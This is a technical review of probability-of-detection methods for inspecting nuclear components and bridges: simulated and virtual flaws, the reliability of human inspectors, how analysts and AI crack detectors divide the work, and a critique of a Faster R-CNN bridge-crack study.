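A simulator uses the geometry of the part, the flaw and the probe to calculate the signal that the instrument would record. It can place a crack at any position or angle, so it can produce new flaws as well as copies of existing ones. Model-assisted POD uses these calculations in place of some or all of the physical specimens in a trial.

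Iooss and Le Gratiet (2017), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes*, set out the calculation for an eddy current inspection of worn steam generator tubes. Let G be the simulated signal, a the flaw size, t the decision threshold and X everything else that varies. Then

POD(a) = P(G(a, X) > t)

In their example, X contains the tube's wall thickness, the heights of two flaws and the gaps between them and a nearby support bar. The engineer assigns each input a probability distribution, draws many sets of values, and calculates the share of simulated signals above the threshold. The calculated POD depends on those distributions, so it will be wrong if real gaps vary more than the engineer assumed, even if the simulation models the physics perfectly.

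Each simulator run is slow, so Iooss and Le Gratiet did only 100 and fitted a faster statistical approximation to the results. Their confidence bound covers the error in that approximation and the error from using a limited number of random draws. Both errors concern how well the calculation reproduces the simulator, so the bound also needs to allow for any difference between the simulator and a real inspection.

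Engineers can measure that difference by scanning specimens and comparing the recorded signals with the simulated ones. *Validation of Ultrasonic Nondestructive Examination (NDE) Computational Models*, a PNNL report for the NRC, proposes a framework for this comparison that allows for errors in both the measurements and the model. *Ultrasonic Modeling and Simulation for Nuclear Nondestructive Evaluation* (Jacob and Diaz, 2023) gives guidance intended as the basis for an industry document on best practice.

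The earlier invented signal model shows how the simulator's error should enter the bound. Signals followed 10 + 30·ln a with a scatter of 9 points, and a threshold of 40 gave an a90 of 4.0 mm. Suppose those figures came from a simulator, which engineers then checked on nine physical flaws. The real signals agreed with the simulation on average, but they scattered by 9 points, so the average difference is uncertain by 9/√9, or 3 points. To be 95% confident, the engineers must allow for real signals that are weaker by 1.645 × 3, or about 5 points:

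ln a90/95 = (40 − 10 + 5 + 1.28 × 9) / 30

This gives an a90/95 of 4.7 mm. A million more simulations would not reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from having checked only nine real flaws. Checking 36 would halve the allowance and bring a90/95 down to about 4.3 mm. The example assumes the simulator's error is the same at every flaw size. If the error changes with size or angle, the engineers also need specimens that cover the relevant sizes and angles.

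### Simulated X-rays and human readers

Xia, Meeker and colleagues present a full example in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (November 22, 2026). They used XRSIM, an X-ray simulator, to make images of a weld containing 105 cracks, with up to three in each image. They varied the depth, width, angle and position of the cracks, and included more near the limit of visibility. Five people read all the images twice, about a week apart.

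This produced 1,050 results, which Xia and colleagues treated as repeated readings of a smaller set of cracks. Their model includes a difficulty level for each crack, a skill level for each reader, and variation between repeated readings. Expressed as crack depth, the standard deviation was 14.9 microns between cracks, 4.1 between readers and 2.1 between repeated readings. Differences between cracks account for about 91% of the variance, calculated by squaring these figures and adding a small term for particular pairs of crack and reader.

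Testing with copies of one crack can be misleading. Based on the median estimates, an average reader would have a 90% chance of finding a crack of average difficulty if it were about 36 microns deep. For a randomly chosen reader and crack, the depth needed for the same chance is about 53 microns. A trial that used only copies of the average crack would miss most of that difference. Some of the variation between cracks came from their position in the weld, which a developer could reproduce by moving the copies, but some came from their width and angle.

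The study's weakest point is its link to real welds. Xia and colleagues show that XRSIM predicts the density of X-ray film to within about 2% over a range of aluminium thicknesses and reproduces the appearance of a real pore in a casting. Neither check tests whether people find a simulated weld crack as often as a real one. The simulated cracks were simple, open notches, whereas real cracks can be tight and irregular. Xia and colleagues note that turning a very tight crack by a few degrees can make it disappear from the image. Their bound accounts for variation between cracks, readers and readings but not for simulator error, so it is probably too narrow for a real inspection.

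Simulated flaws can also be too easy to detect. The second virtual round robin included two ultrasonic flaws modelled as simple notches, and all five teams found both. Virkkunen and colleagues say that earlier studies also found simulated flaws easier to detect than real ones.

### Generating signals with a neural network

Physics simulation can require a lot of computing, and in *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* (2026), Watson says the results are not fully realistic in some cases. His slides describe a 12-month EPRI project with CNNP to train a neural network that generates ultrasonic data. EPRI had already published results from an earlier network for corrosion and had compared generated signals from artificial notches with physics simulations. The new project will assess realism using measures such as echo timing and strength, and explore whether the network can extrapolate to flaws outside its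 training data.

Generating flaws unlike those in the training data would be the most valuable use of a generative network, and it is the hardest to check. A network trained on ten corrosion pits can produce endless variations on them, but its training data does not show what a different kind of pit looks like. A physics simulator can at least apply the same equations to an unfamiliar shape. Even if generated signals closely matched real ones in timing and strength, a detector might depend on some other detail of the signal. The generated data would be convincing as test material only if detectors missed generated and real flaws at similar rates.

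### When one generator makes both sets of flaws

A developer who runs out of real flaws may use the same generator for training and testing, which can inflate the test result in two ways. First, the generator may leave a trace, such as a faint edge around an implanted signal or a repeated pattern of noise. A detector that learns the trace will find every virtual flaw in the test but may miss real ones. Second, the generator may omit some features of real flaws. If it never produces tight, tilted cracks, for example, the detector will not learn to find them, and the test will not show this weakness because it contains none.

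The copied patches of sound metal in the 2019 study protect against the first problem, at least for traces that both kinds of copying leave. Aalto University goes further in its instructions for the second round robin, describing virtual flaws as indistinguishable from normal ones in the data. A neural network might tell them apart even if no inspector can. A direct check would be to train a separate network to distinguish implanted flaws from originals and see whether it does better than chance. That check would not help with the second problem, because a perfect copy of an easily detected crack is just as easy to detect as the original.

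Supporters of virtual flaws would reply that this circularity is avoidable. Developers can divide the source cracks before making any copies, so that no crack contributes to both training and testing. This extends Sun and colleagues' rule that each specimen be used for only one of the two. It prevents the detector from memorising particular cracks, though any fault in the generator would still affect both sets. Testing on physical specimens that were not used in training removes that fault as well.

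The reactor lid detector offers some support for this reply. EPRI had added virtual flaws to the detector's training data, according to EPRI Journal, and the detector found every flaw in the physical specimens at Ringhals. The limits of that trial apply here too.

Physical specimens can also show how far to trust virtual test flaws. An independent laboratory could run a detector on a set of real flaws and on virtual versions of them, then count how often the results differ. If the results matched for all 29 of 29 independent pairs, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence that they would differ for no more than about 10% of such flaws. That would justify using virtual flaws to compare two detectors or to plan a trial, a use that Meyer and Holmes already recommend. It would not justify a claim of 99% POD, because the detector could still miss about 10% of real flaws while finding their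 virtual versions, and the claim allows it to miss only 1%.

The NRC and PNNL are still working on the question. According to the agenda for the NRC's annual exchange with the industry, they gave a presentation on virtual flaw technology on January 22, 2026, followed by a talk on expanding and refining virtual mock-ups. Elen lists testing the commercial detector Box on virtually modified flaws among PNNL's next steps. PNNL already has Box's results on physical welds, so it could make virtual versions of the same flaws and count how often Box's results differ between the two.

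## How well human inspectors do, alone and with AI help

An owner considering a detector needs to know how many flaws people miss without it and how many they miss with it. Researchers have measured how many flaws bridge inspectors miss on their own and found very large differences between individuals. They have published much less about how many flaws people miss when working with a detector, which depends heavily on how the owner divides the work between analyst and detector.

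### Bridge inspectors

In FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks at seven bridges. One of the two tasks that called for close inspection from a lift was on a disused steel bridge, where the researchers had planted a crack-like mark at a small weld and removed the head of a rivet. Of the 42 inspectors who did this task, three reported the crack and two reported the missing rivet head. They had three hours but took 75 minutes on average. Only about half looked behind the cross-members at the ends of the span, and fewer than half used a flashlight, although the light was poor.

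On another bridge, 44 inspectors examined welds where the researchers had identified seven apparent cracks, 5 to 30 mm long. The inspectors reported them on 12 of 304 occasions (3.9%) and made false calls at 0.6% of the other weld locations. FHWA later tested the seven places with dye and magnetic particles, which reveal surface cracks, and neither method gave any response. The marks were probably not cracks, so the 3.9% is not a POD for cracks, and an inspector who saw a mark and ignored it may have been right. The loose bolts on the same bridge are better evidence. Their nuts stood at least 4 mm clear of the plate, and the inspectors reported them on 31 of 128 occasions (24%).

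For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) made the cracks themselves, so there was no doubt about what was a crack. At Purdue University, they hung short pieces of girder and plate from a frame 25 feet above the ground, so inspectors had to work from a lift. The 147 painted specimens contained 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. Thirty working inspectors examined them, each taking just over four hours.

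On average, an inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks (65%). The best found 60 (86%) and the worst 22 (31%). Luck cannot explain that range, because if every inspector had a true detection rate of 65%, about 28 of the 30 would have scored between 54% and 76%. False calls varied even more, from 14 to 268, with an average of 90. Some of these were notes of a "possible" crack that needed further testing, which Campbell and colleagues counted as false calls because the follow-up costs money.

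The Purdue inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks. In the threshold model, an inspector who reports fainter signs should find more cracks and also make more false calls. The inspectors evidently differed in their ability to tell a crack from a scratch, and telling the weaker ones to be more cautious would not have made them as accurate as the others.

The fitted POD curve reaches 50% at a crack length of 1 inch and 90% at 5½ inches, slightly longer than the longest crack in the trial. Campbell and colleagues could not calculate a90/95 because the inspectors' results varied too much. Three of the 30 inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, and excluding them lowers the length for 90% detection to 4½ inches. The curve is based on 2,100 results from only 70 cracks.

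The curve probably also overstates how well people find small fatigue cracks. Of the 24 cracks shorter than 1½ inches, 17 were fine cuts made at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. After allowing for length, inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find these cuts than the other two types of crack, which the researchers had grown by repeated loading.

More experienced inspectors did no better. Each additional year on the job was associated with a POD about 0.2 points lower, an effect too small to matter, while an extra hour of inspection was associated with a POD about four points higher. Campbell and colleagues learned from talking to the inspectors that most had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, which may be why experience did not help. The researchers recommend that inspectors pass a practical test, which US bridge rules do not require.

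Detection rates were much lower in two other parts of the study. Inspectors looking up from the ground found 4% of the cracks, some of which were hidden from below. On unpainted weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, inspectors found 11%. The 11% is too low for a bridge in use, because rust had grown over the stationary cracks, whereas traffic would have kept them fresh. The 65% for painted steel may be too high, since the inspectors knew they were taking a test and had reason to expect cracks.

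### Ultrasonic inspectors and analysts

The second virtual round robin showed that ultrasonic inspectors also differ widely. In PANI, a British programme that began in 1997, 20 operators inspected the same test pieces by manual ultrasound (Bainbridge and McGrath, 2001, in *Non-Destructive Testing*). According to BINDT's *Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry*, the first study led to recommendations for practice specimens, aids for scanning and recording, and procedures written for each shape of part. Performance varied enough in the first two studies that the third, HSE's *Programme for the assessment of NDT in industry. PANI 3*, aimed to reduce the differences between operators.

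Detectors that read recorded data cannot help with manual ultrasound, because it leaves no recording. EPRI Journal reported in December 2025 that EPRI planned to demonstrate prototypes for assisting manual inspection in 2026.

The best evidence about human error in reading recorded inspection data comes from flaws that analysts missed at nuclear plants. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) reviewed several such cases for the NRC and drew on interviews with 37 examiners. At the Palisades plant, a cracked tube in the reactor lid leaked in 2018. The crack had been visible in the ultrasonic data from eight inspections over 11 years. Analysts mistook its signal for an effect of the tube's shape, partly because their training focused on cracks that start from the outer surface and this one was on the inner surface. They also compared each scan only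 with the one before, so they did not notice how much the crack had grown over the years.

At the Shearon Harris plant, a 2013 review found a flaw that analysts had missed the year before. One investigation concluded that the signal was hard to detect and that the plant could have done little about it. NRC inspectors pointed to cramped, noisy working conditions, distraction, and fatigue from long hours. Nobody had independently reviewed the data at either plant. Both cases involved reactor lids, where the inspection can delay the plant's restart and analysts feel pressure to finish.

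A detector would not have helped in every case. At the North Anna plant, inspectors using manual ultrasound missed five large flaws in a weld, two of which became obvious only when they leaked during machining. Sanquist and colleagues say in their introduction that the equipment could detect the flaws in every failure they discuss, but their account of North Anna casts doubt on this. The probes sent sound into the metal at about 30 degrees instead of the specified 40, and later modelling showed that they had limited ability to detect flaws on the inside of the pipe.

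These cases show how analysts miss flaws, but not how often. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many flaws analysts found and how many remain undiscovered.

### Trials of people working with a detector

Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with a detector's help and 60% without. The study is *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers do not describe the six participants as inspectors. They taught the participants to recognise cracks from sample images and gave them two minutes to practise driving a small wheeled robot.

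Each participant then steered the robot around an enclosure hung with printed pictures of cracked and sound concrete, watching through its camera. They did this for three minutes with plain video and three minutes with a detector drawing boxes around possible cracks. Half used the detector first. All six did better with it, and their average score rose from 60% to 90%. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10, but frustration barely changed, partly because of the detector's false calls.

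If the detector had made no difference, the chance of all six improving would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. It therefore probably did help, at least for this task, but how much is uncertain. Participants reported only a total number of cracks at the end of each run, so a false call could cancel out a miss. Kim and colleagues do not give the number of cracks, the false calls or the detector's score on its own, so it is unclear whether the participants added anything to what the detector had already found. Three minutes is also too short for anyone to get tired or stop checking. Kim and colleagues state that their data cannot support conclusions about operational safety.

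The only comparisons of computer vision with human inspectors that Kompanets and colleagues know of are case studies. They describe two others, which reached opposite conclusions. In one, the software mistook most surface irregularities for cracks. In the other, a drone with a detector found cracks in concrete piers that an inspector had missed. Both studies compared the software with an inspector, so neither shows how well the two would do together. The Ringhals qualification tested analysts and a detector together but had no unaided group for comparison.

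In a more convincing trial, the same analysts would review similar sets of data with and without the detector's marks. If the detector raised their detection rate from 80% to 90%, the trial would need about 200 independent flaws in each set to have an 80% chance of showing that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more than any physical specimen trial described so far included.

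### How the division of labour sets the miss rate

Without such trials, a simple calculation can at least show which quantities matter. Let d be the share of flaws that the detector marks, c the share of marked flaws that the analyst confirms, and u the share of unmarked flaws that the analyst finds anyway. The combined POD is

POD = d·c + (1 − d)·u

Take 1,000 flaws, with invented rates. An unaided analyst finds 800. The detector marks 950, and the analyst confirms 90% of those.

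If the analyst sees only the marked data, u is zero and all 50 unmarked flaws are missed. The analyst also wrongly dismisses 95 marked flaws, for a total of 145 misses, compared with 200 for the unaided analyst. With this detector, screening misses fewer flaws than the unaided analyst as long as the analyst confirms more than 84% of the marked flaws (0.80/0.95).

If the analyst sees all the data with the marks displayed, the result depends on u. An analyst who searches the unmarked areas as well as before finds 40 of the 50 unmarked flaws, leaving 105 misses in total. An analyst who trusts the detector and finds only 10 of the 50 leaves 135. In the second case, the plant pays for a complete reading that prevents only ten more misses than screening.

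In a third arrangement, the detector reads second and can add reports but not remove them. The table assumes that the analyst accepts 90% of the detector's correct marks on flaws the analyst missed in the first reading.

| Arrangement | Flaws missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 200 |
| Analyst sees only marked data | 145 |
| Analyst sees all data with marks, finds 80% of unmarked flaws | 105 |
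| Analyst sees all data with marks, finds 20% of unmarked flaws | 135 |
| Analyst reads first, finds 80% of the flaws the detector misses | 29 |
| Analyst reads first, finds 20% of the flaws the detector misses | 56 |

Having analysts read the data before they see the AI's marks works best because each flaw has two chances of being found, but it saves no time. The 90% acceptance rate may also be too high. Analysts at Palisades saw the crack's signal and explained it away, and they might have done the same if the AI had marked it.

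The last two rows differ even though the analyst's overall detection rate is 80% in both. If the analyst and the detector miss flaws independently, the share that both miss is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. When the same flaws are difficult for both, the share is larger:

P(both miss) = m_a·m_d + ρ√(m_a(1 − m_a)·m_d(1 − m_d))

Here m_a and m_d are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.34 raises the shared misses from 1% to 4%, as in the last row.

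Some correlation is likely even when analysts never see the marks. All 30 inspectors at Purdue missed the same three cracks, one of them 3¼ inches long, although 23 found the smallest crack in the trial. If each inspector had missed cracks independently at the average rate of 35%, the chance of all 30 missing a particular crack would have been practically zero (0.35³⁰). People could not see those three cracks, so adding more inspectors would not have helped. A detector that works from different information might find them, but one trained on images that people labelled by eye is less likely to.

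The hardest quantity to measure is u, because a trial needs flaws that the detector misses. If the detector marks 95% of flaws, a tester would need about 580 flaws to get 29 unmarked ones. The tester could use far fewer by deleting the marks from flaws the detector found, but those flaws may be easier for people to spot than the ones it really misses.

### Attention, reliance and skill

Developers argue that detectors will make analysts more attentive. Czeszumska's presentation for EPRI proposes the detector as a way to address three causes of missed flaws taken from Sanquist and colleagues: fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review. At 90 minutes a tube, reading a lid with 78 tubes takes 117 hours. With the detector, the presentation allows two minutes a tube, or less than three hours for the whole lid. NRC research on recorded ultrasonic data recommends reading without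 interruption, which is easier when each tube takes two minutes.

The argument is plausible, but the presentation does not report how many flaws analysts missed with and without the detector. The benefit also depends on how the plant uses the time it saves. It could let analysts rest, pay for a second person to read all the data, or shorten the outage. Shortening the outage, which was Vattenfall's aim at Ringhals according to EPRI Journal, may leave the pressure to finish as great as before. Screening also does not provide an independent review, because the analyst reads only what the detector has selected. A flaw is reported only if the detector selects it and the analyst then recognizes it.

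The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. At Ringhals, analysts came to trust the detector within days, while working on data that may have contained no flaws. At Palisades, one analyst explained a signal as harmless, and later analysts started from that explanation and accepted it for years. An analyst using AI could similarly start by assuming that an unmarked region has no flaws, even when reading all the data.

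Rare flaws create a second problem. On a sound reactor lid, every mark is a false call, and an analyst who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a real flaw. In the screening example, if the analyst confirmed 80% of marked flaws instead of 90%, the combined POD would fall to 76%, below the unaided analyst's 80%. Unaided analysts also grow used to finding no flaws, so a fair comparison would test aided and unaided analysts after long periods without any.

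Human factors researchers have long expected trade-offs of this kind. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Operator performance in non destructive testing* argues that more automation makes the human role more important. Aldrin's *Intelligence Augmentation and Human-Machine Interface Best Practices for NDT 4.0 Reliability* (2020) treats the interface between inspector and software as a critical link. EPRI cites Sanquist and colleagues' remedies in support of its detector, but they also warn that new technology meant to solve one human problem generally creates other, unanticipated ones.

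Loss of skill is harder to judge. Analysts who read about 3% of the data get little practice at searching the rest, which they would have to do if the detector failed or the weld was unfamiliar. But they would spend more time on ambiguous signals, which are the hardest part of the job. The Purdue results also suggest that inspectors learn little from routine work when they seldom see a crack and nobody tells them what they missed. Sanquist and colleagues recommend practice specimens, and possibly simulators, because these give trainees feedback.

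A plant could give its analysts practice and measure their performance by inserting virtual flaws into the data they read, leaving some unmarked, and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Over several outages, the results would show whether the analysts were still searching the unmarked areas. The plant would have to keep the virtual flaws out of the official record, and the results would apply to real flaws only if the virtual ones were equally hard to find.

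## Computer vision on photographs of real bridges

Photographs from routine inspections show real cracks in working structures, with the dirt and poor light that specimens usually lack. In August 2026, Kompanets and colleagues used such photographs to draw a POD curve for a detector of fatigue cracks in steel bridges and compared it with two curves for human inspectors. They conclude that the detector outperforms people on cracks shorter than about 150 mm. How far that result holds on a bridge depends on how and why the photographs were taken.

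### The photographs and the network

The collection holds 6,163 photographs that inspectors took over several years, from half a metre to five metres away. The bridges were in use, so dust, oil stains and insects appear in the pictures. The POD test used the 239 photographs in which inspectors' markings on the steel showed the crack's length. Kompanets and colleagues kept all 239 out of training and trained the network on most of the remaining photographs, chosen at random.

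The network is a Faster R-CNN, a common design for finding objects in images. It resizes each photograph so that the longer side is 1,500 pixels, proposes boxes that might contain a crack, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. It then discards unlikely and overlapping boxes. Because cracks are long and thin, the team let the network propose longer and narrower boxes than the standard version.

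The team set the decision threshold at 0.01, close to the bottom of the scale. At that setting, the detector missed about 10% of the 239 cracks (roughly 24) and made false calls in 20% of the images. Most false calls were on dark lines that resembled cracks. The team seems to have chosen the threshold after seeing these error rates, which can make a detector look more accurate than it is, but a threshold this low leaves little room for fine-tuning.

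Kompanets and colleagues accept the false calls because a person can easily dismiss them. At the rate in the POD test, a drone survey of 10,000 photographs would produce about 2,000 with at least one false call to check. The true number could be higher or lower, because every photograph in the test contains a crack, so the test doesn't measure the false-call rate on photographs of sound steel.

### The detector's curve and two human curves

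The fitted curve, with the crack length a in millimetres, is

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = −1.890 + 0.858·ln a

For a 50 mm crack, ln a is 3.91 and the right-hand side is 1.47. The odds of detection are e^1.47, or 4.3 to 1, which is a POD of 81%. The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths and for the two human curves. One comes from Campbell and colleagues' trial at Purdue University, and DNV GL recommends the other for planning inspections of offshore structures.

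| Crack length | Detector | Inspectors, Purdue curve | Inspectors, DNV GL curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 66% | 47% | 36% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% (extrapolated) | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% (extrapolated) | 88% |

The detector reaches a 90% probability of detection at a crack length of 117 mm, compared with 139 mm for the Purdue inspectors and 372 mm for the DNV GL curve. Kompanets and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around the detector's curve but do not report an a90/95, which would be longer than 117 mm.

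The detector's curve is also unusually flat. Doubling the length of a crack multiplies the odds of detection by only 1.8, so the detector still misses about 5% of cracks 300 mm long. Taken literally, the curve reaches 99% only when a crack is 1.9 metres long. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that the network may treat long cracks as background because photographs of them have to include much of the surrounding structure.

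The human advantage on long cracks is less certain than it looks in the table. The longest crack at Purdue was 137 mm, so the last two figures in that column depend on the shape of the curve, as Kompanets and colleagues acknowledge. All 30 inspectors there missed one 83 mm crack, so the true detection rate for people might level off below 99.5%.

The comparison also leaves out the person who checks the detector's boxes. If that person confirmed 90% of the correct boxes, as in the invented example for screening, the combined POD would fall to 73% at 50 mm and 80% at 100 mm. The Purdue inspectors would then overtake the detector at a length of about 95 mm instead of about 150 mm.

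### Simulating the cracks left behind

Whether one method misses more damage than another depends on the lengths of the cracks in the bridge, so Kompanets and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation to imitate many inspections. The computer draws a crack length from an assumed distribution, looks up the POD for that length on each method's curve and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above a method's POD, that method has missed the crack. The simulation continues until every method has missed at least a million cracks. For each method, the team then divides the total length of the missed cracks by the total length of all cracks.

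They tried 12 distributions, with three average lengths and four degrees of spread. The results below are for distributions in which the standard deviation equals the average.

| Average crack length | Missed by the detector | Missed, Purdue curve | Missed, DNV GL curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 mm | 20% | 34% | 43% |
| 118 mm | 9% | 12% | 22% |
| 372 mm | 3.7% | 1.7% | 9% |

The share of crack length missed does not show whether the missed cracks are long or short, so Kompanets and colleagues also use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is larger when the missed cracks differ more in length from the original population. When the average crack length is 372 mm, the divergence is 0.22 for the detector and 2.28 for the Purdue curve.

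Suppose a large stock of bridges has 1,000 cracks of 50 mm and 1,000 of 300 mm. The detector would miss about 188 short cracks and 47 long ones, while inspectors who perform as the Purdue curve predicts would miss about 384 short and 5 long. The detector misses fewer cracks in total, but an owner worried about fracture might still prefer the inspectors, if the extrapolated part of their curve is right.

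Simulating a million misses makes the arithmetic precise but adds no evidence about the detector. Every simulated miss uses the best-fitting curve from the same 239 photographs, so the results are subject to all of that curve's uncertainty and any bias in the photographs.

### How close the camera must be

A crack is easier to detect when it covers more pixels. The resolution r, in pixels per millimetre of steel, depends on the distance d to the surface and the angle θ that one pixel covers:

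r = 1/(θd)

Kompanets and colleagues added resolution to the POD model and obtained

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = −3.446 + 0.881·ln a + 1.058·ln r

This model fits the data much better than length alone. The two coefficients are similar, which suggests that detection depends mainly on the crack's length in pixels. Halving the distance to the steel improves detection about as much as making the crack 2.3 times as long. The next table gives distances for one of the team's example cameras, with θ equal to 0.000125 radians.

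| Resolution (pixels per mm) | Distance | POD at 50 mm | POD at 100 mm | POD at 300 mm | 90% size, a90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 m | 32% | 47% | 70% | 1,390 mm |
| 1.5 | 5.3 m | 61% | 74% | 88% | 372 mm |
| 3 | 2.7 m | 76% | 85% | 94% | 162 mm |
| 17 | 0.5 m | 95% | 97% | 99% | 20 mm |

Kompanets and colleagues conclude that the detector needs more than about 3 pixels per millimetre to outperform visual inspection, but their simulations support this only as a rough guide. At 1.5 pixels per millimetre, the detector already misses slightly less crack length than the DNV GL curve for visual inspection predicts in most cases, though always more than the Purdue curve predicts. At 3 pixels per millimetre, it misses slightly less than the Purdue curve predicts when cracks average 118 mm, but more when they average 372 mm. The paper's closing claim that the detector outperforms visual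 inspection across the whole range of crack lengths when the camera is less than 3 metres away is therefore too strong, unless the Purdue curve is wrong for long cracks.

The best result in the table requires the camera to be within arm's length, where a human inspector would be. Covering the same surface also takes about 32 times as many images at 17 pixels per millimetre as at 3, because an image 4,608 pixels wide covers only 27 centimetres of steel instead of about 1.5 metres. More images could also mean more false calls.

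A camera with more pixels may not remove the need to fly close, because the network shrinks every photograph to 1,500 pixels on its longer side. The DJI Zenmuse P1, one of the drone cameras that Kompanets and colleagues consider, takes images 8,192 pixels wide. Shrinking one of these images would reduce its resolution from 3 pixels per millimetre to about 0.55. The collection's largest images were only 4,608 pixels wide, so the 3-pixel rule does not apply to this camera. An operator could cut each image into tiles before analysis, but would then need a new trial, because tiling changes the network's input.

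To get at least 60 images into each resolution band, the team added half-size and quarter-size copies of the 239 photographs. A shrunken copy of a sharp close-up has fewer pixels, but it lacks the blur, glare and awkward angles of a picture taken from a moving drone, so the distances in the table are probably too long.

### Cracks that people had already found

All 239 cracks entered the test because an inspector had found them, measured them and photographed them. The curve therefore describes how often the detector finds cracks that people also find. Let h be the share of cracks that inspectors find, d the detector's POD for those cracks, and x its POD for the cracks inspectors miss. The detector's POD for all cracks of that length is

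POD = h·d + (1 − h)·x

At 50 mm, the Purdue curve gives h as 62%, and the detector's curve gives d as 81%. If the detector found the cracks inspectors missed just as easily, its overall POD would also be 81%. If it found only 20% of them, its overall POD would be 58%, below the inspectors' 62%. To match the inspectors, the detector would have to find at least 30% of the 50 mm cracks they miss and 48% of the 100 mm cracks they miss. Some cracks are hard for both inspectors and the detector to find, so x is probably lower than d, which would make the published curve too high.

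This bias, which Kompanets and colleagues do not discuss, also weakens their recommendation to use the detector together with human inspectors. The benefit of adding a detector depends on x, and the test included no cracks that people had missed. The recommendation is still plausible, because the I-40 fracture was visible in drone video that nobody acted on, but testing x would require many more cases like it.

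The markings on the steel are a second concern. Every photograph in the POD test shows at least one, because the team needed it to read the crack's length. Photographs with markings but no legible length could be used for training, so the network could have learned that writing on steel means a crack is nearby. In some places inspectors had also scraped off the paint to expose the crack's tips, making the crack easier to see. Both effects would raise the measured POD, and Kompanets and colleagues address neither. They could test the first by digitally erasing the markings and running the network again, or by running it on photographs of similar markings on sound steel.

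The inspectors also aimed the camera, and someone photographing a known crack stands close and puts it in view. A drone surveying a girder may catch the same crack at the edge of a frame, in shadow or at a steep angle. The resolution model accounts for distance but not for framing, angle or light, so it only partly addresses this bias, which probably also favours the detector.

Kompanets and colleagues kept the 239 photographs out of training so that the network could not memorise them. But they split the collection by photograph, not by bridge, so the network may have trained on other pictures of the same bridge, or even of the same crack. Sun and colleagues' ultrasonic network did far better on new flaws from a pipe it had trained on than on flaws from a different pipe, and the same could happen with bridges.

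Some features of the test work against the detector. The inspectors took the photographs for their own records, some at only 600 by 450 pixels, and a planned survey could use a better camera at a fixed distance. Overlapping images would also give the detector several chances to find each crack. These effects could be large, but they depend on how the survey is run, whereas all 239 photographs are affected by the inspectors having already found the cracks, aimed the camera at them and marked them. The detector's advantage on short cracks is best treated as an upper estimate until someone tests it on cracks that nobody has pointed out.

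### Two concrete bridges, two opposite results

Kompanets and colleagues cite two case studies on concrete bridges that reached opposite conclusions about detectors. For the first, *Asesment of State-of-the-Art Methods for Bridge Inspection*, Wójcik and Żarski (2020) photographed a badly cracked pier from 20 to 30 centimetres away. Covering about 11 square metres took 969 images and an hour and 40 minutes. They combined the images into a map of the surface, traced the cracks by hand, and compared the tracing with the output of DeepCrack, a published network they used without retraining.

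DeepCrack classified 97.5% of the pixels correctly but found only 6.8% of the crack pixels, and only 2.8% of the pixels it marked belonged to cracks. Cracks made up about 0.7% of the surface, so a program that marked nothing would have classified about 99.3% of the pixels correctly. The network marked no cracks until Wójcik and Żarski lowered the threshold from the usual 50% to 6%, and then it also marked pores and other irregularities.

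Most of the cracks were less than 0.2 mm wide, or about two pixels on the map. An outline that was off by two pixels could be scored as missing such a crack completely, yet still lead an inspector to it. The 6.8% is therefore a harsh measure, but Wójcik and Żarski also report that most of the thin cracks were visibly missing from the network's output.

The second case study, *A Comparative Study of Bridge Inspection and Condition Assessment* (2022), describes a drone survey of part of a 30-year-old bridge in South Korea. Two experts inspected the same areas from a ladder truck. On one concrete pier, the drone's detector found everything the experts had reported, plus another crack and three patches of efflorescence, a mineral deposit left by seeping water. Inspection experts later confirmed the efflorescence. On a steel span, the experts noticed a deformed part that the detector did not report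 because its developers had not trained it to detect deformation.

The Korean team trained its networks on about 4,000 images of the kinds of damage it expected, and aimed to measure cracks about 0.3 mm wide. The Polish pier had thinner cracks and an unfamiliar surface. These differences could explain the opposite results without either being wrong. Neither study had a list of true cracks that was independent of human inspection. The Korean study does not report the number of false calls, and the single Polish pier is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate.

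### Crack detectors on unfamiliar photographs

Owners usually want to use a detector on bridges it has never seen. Developers can approximate this by training on one collection of photographs and testing on another. In *Inspect Any Crack*, Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026) adapted a general image-segmentation model to concrete cracks. The adapted model's F1 score was 62.5% on test images from the collection used for training and averaged 69.9% on three other collections.

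The detector probably scored higher on the new collections because they were easier, perhaps with wider cracks or plainer backgrounds. The result is encouraging because performance did not collapse on unfamiliar photographs, but it does not predict the score on a fourth collection. F1 here is also calculated from pixels, so it does not provide a POD. The same model measured cracks well once it had found them, with an average width error of 7.3% at 41 places on images that met the recommended resolution.

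The choice of threshold can make such tests too favourable. *Coarse-to-fine crack cue for robust crack detection* (2025) trains networks on one set of pavement photographs and tests them on three others. Its scores use the threshold that works best on each test set or, for one measure, on each image. A bridge owner cannot choose a threshold that way, because it requires knowing where the cracks are.

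Unfamiliar backgrounds cause false calls as well as misses. The detector in *CERBERUS* (2025), which had not been trained on distracting objects, marked graffiti as a crack with high confidence and made false calls at ordinary seams and where a wall met foliage. In an underpass with varied lighting and more complicated surfaces, it found many but not all of the cracks. Developers can add distractions such as graffiti and seams to the training data, but only the ones they anticipate.

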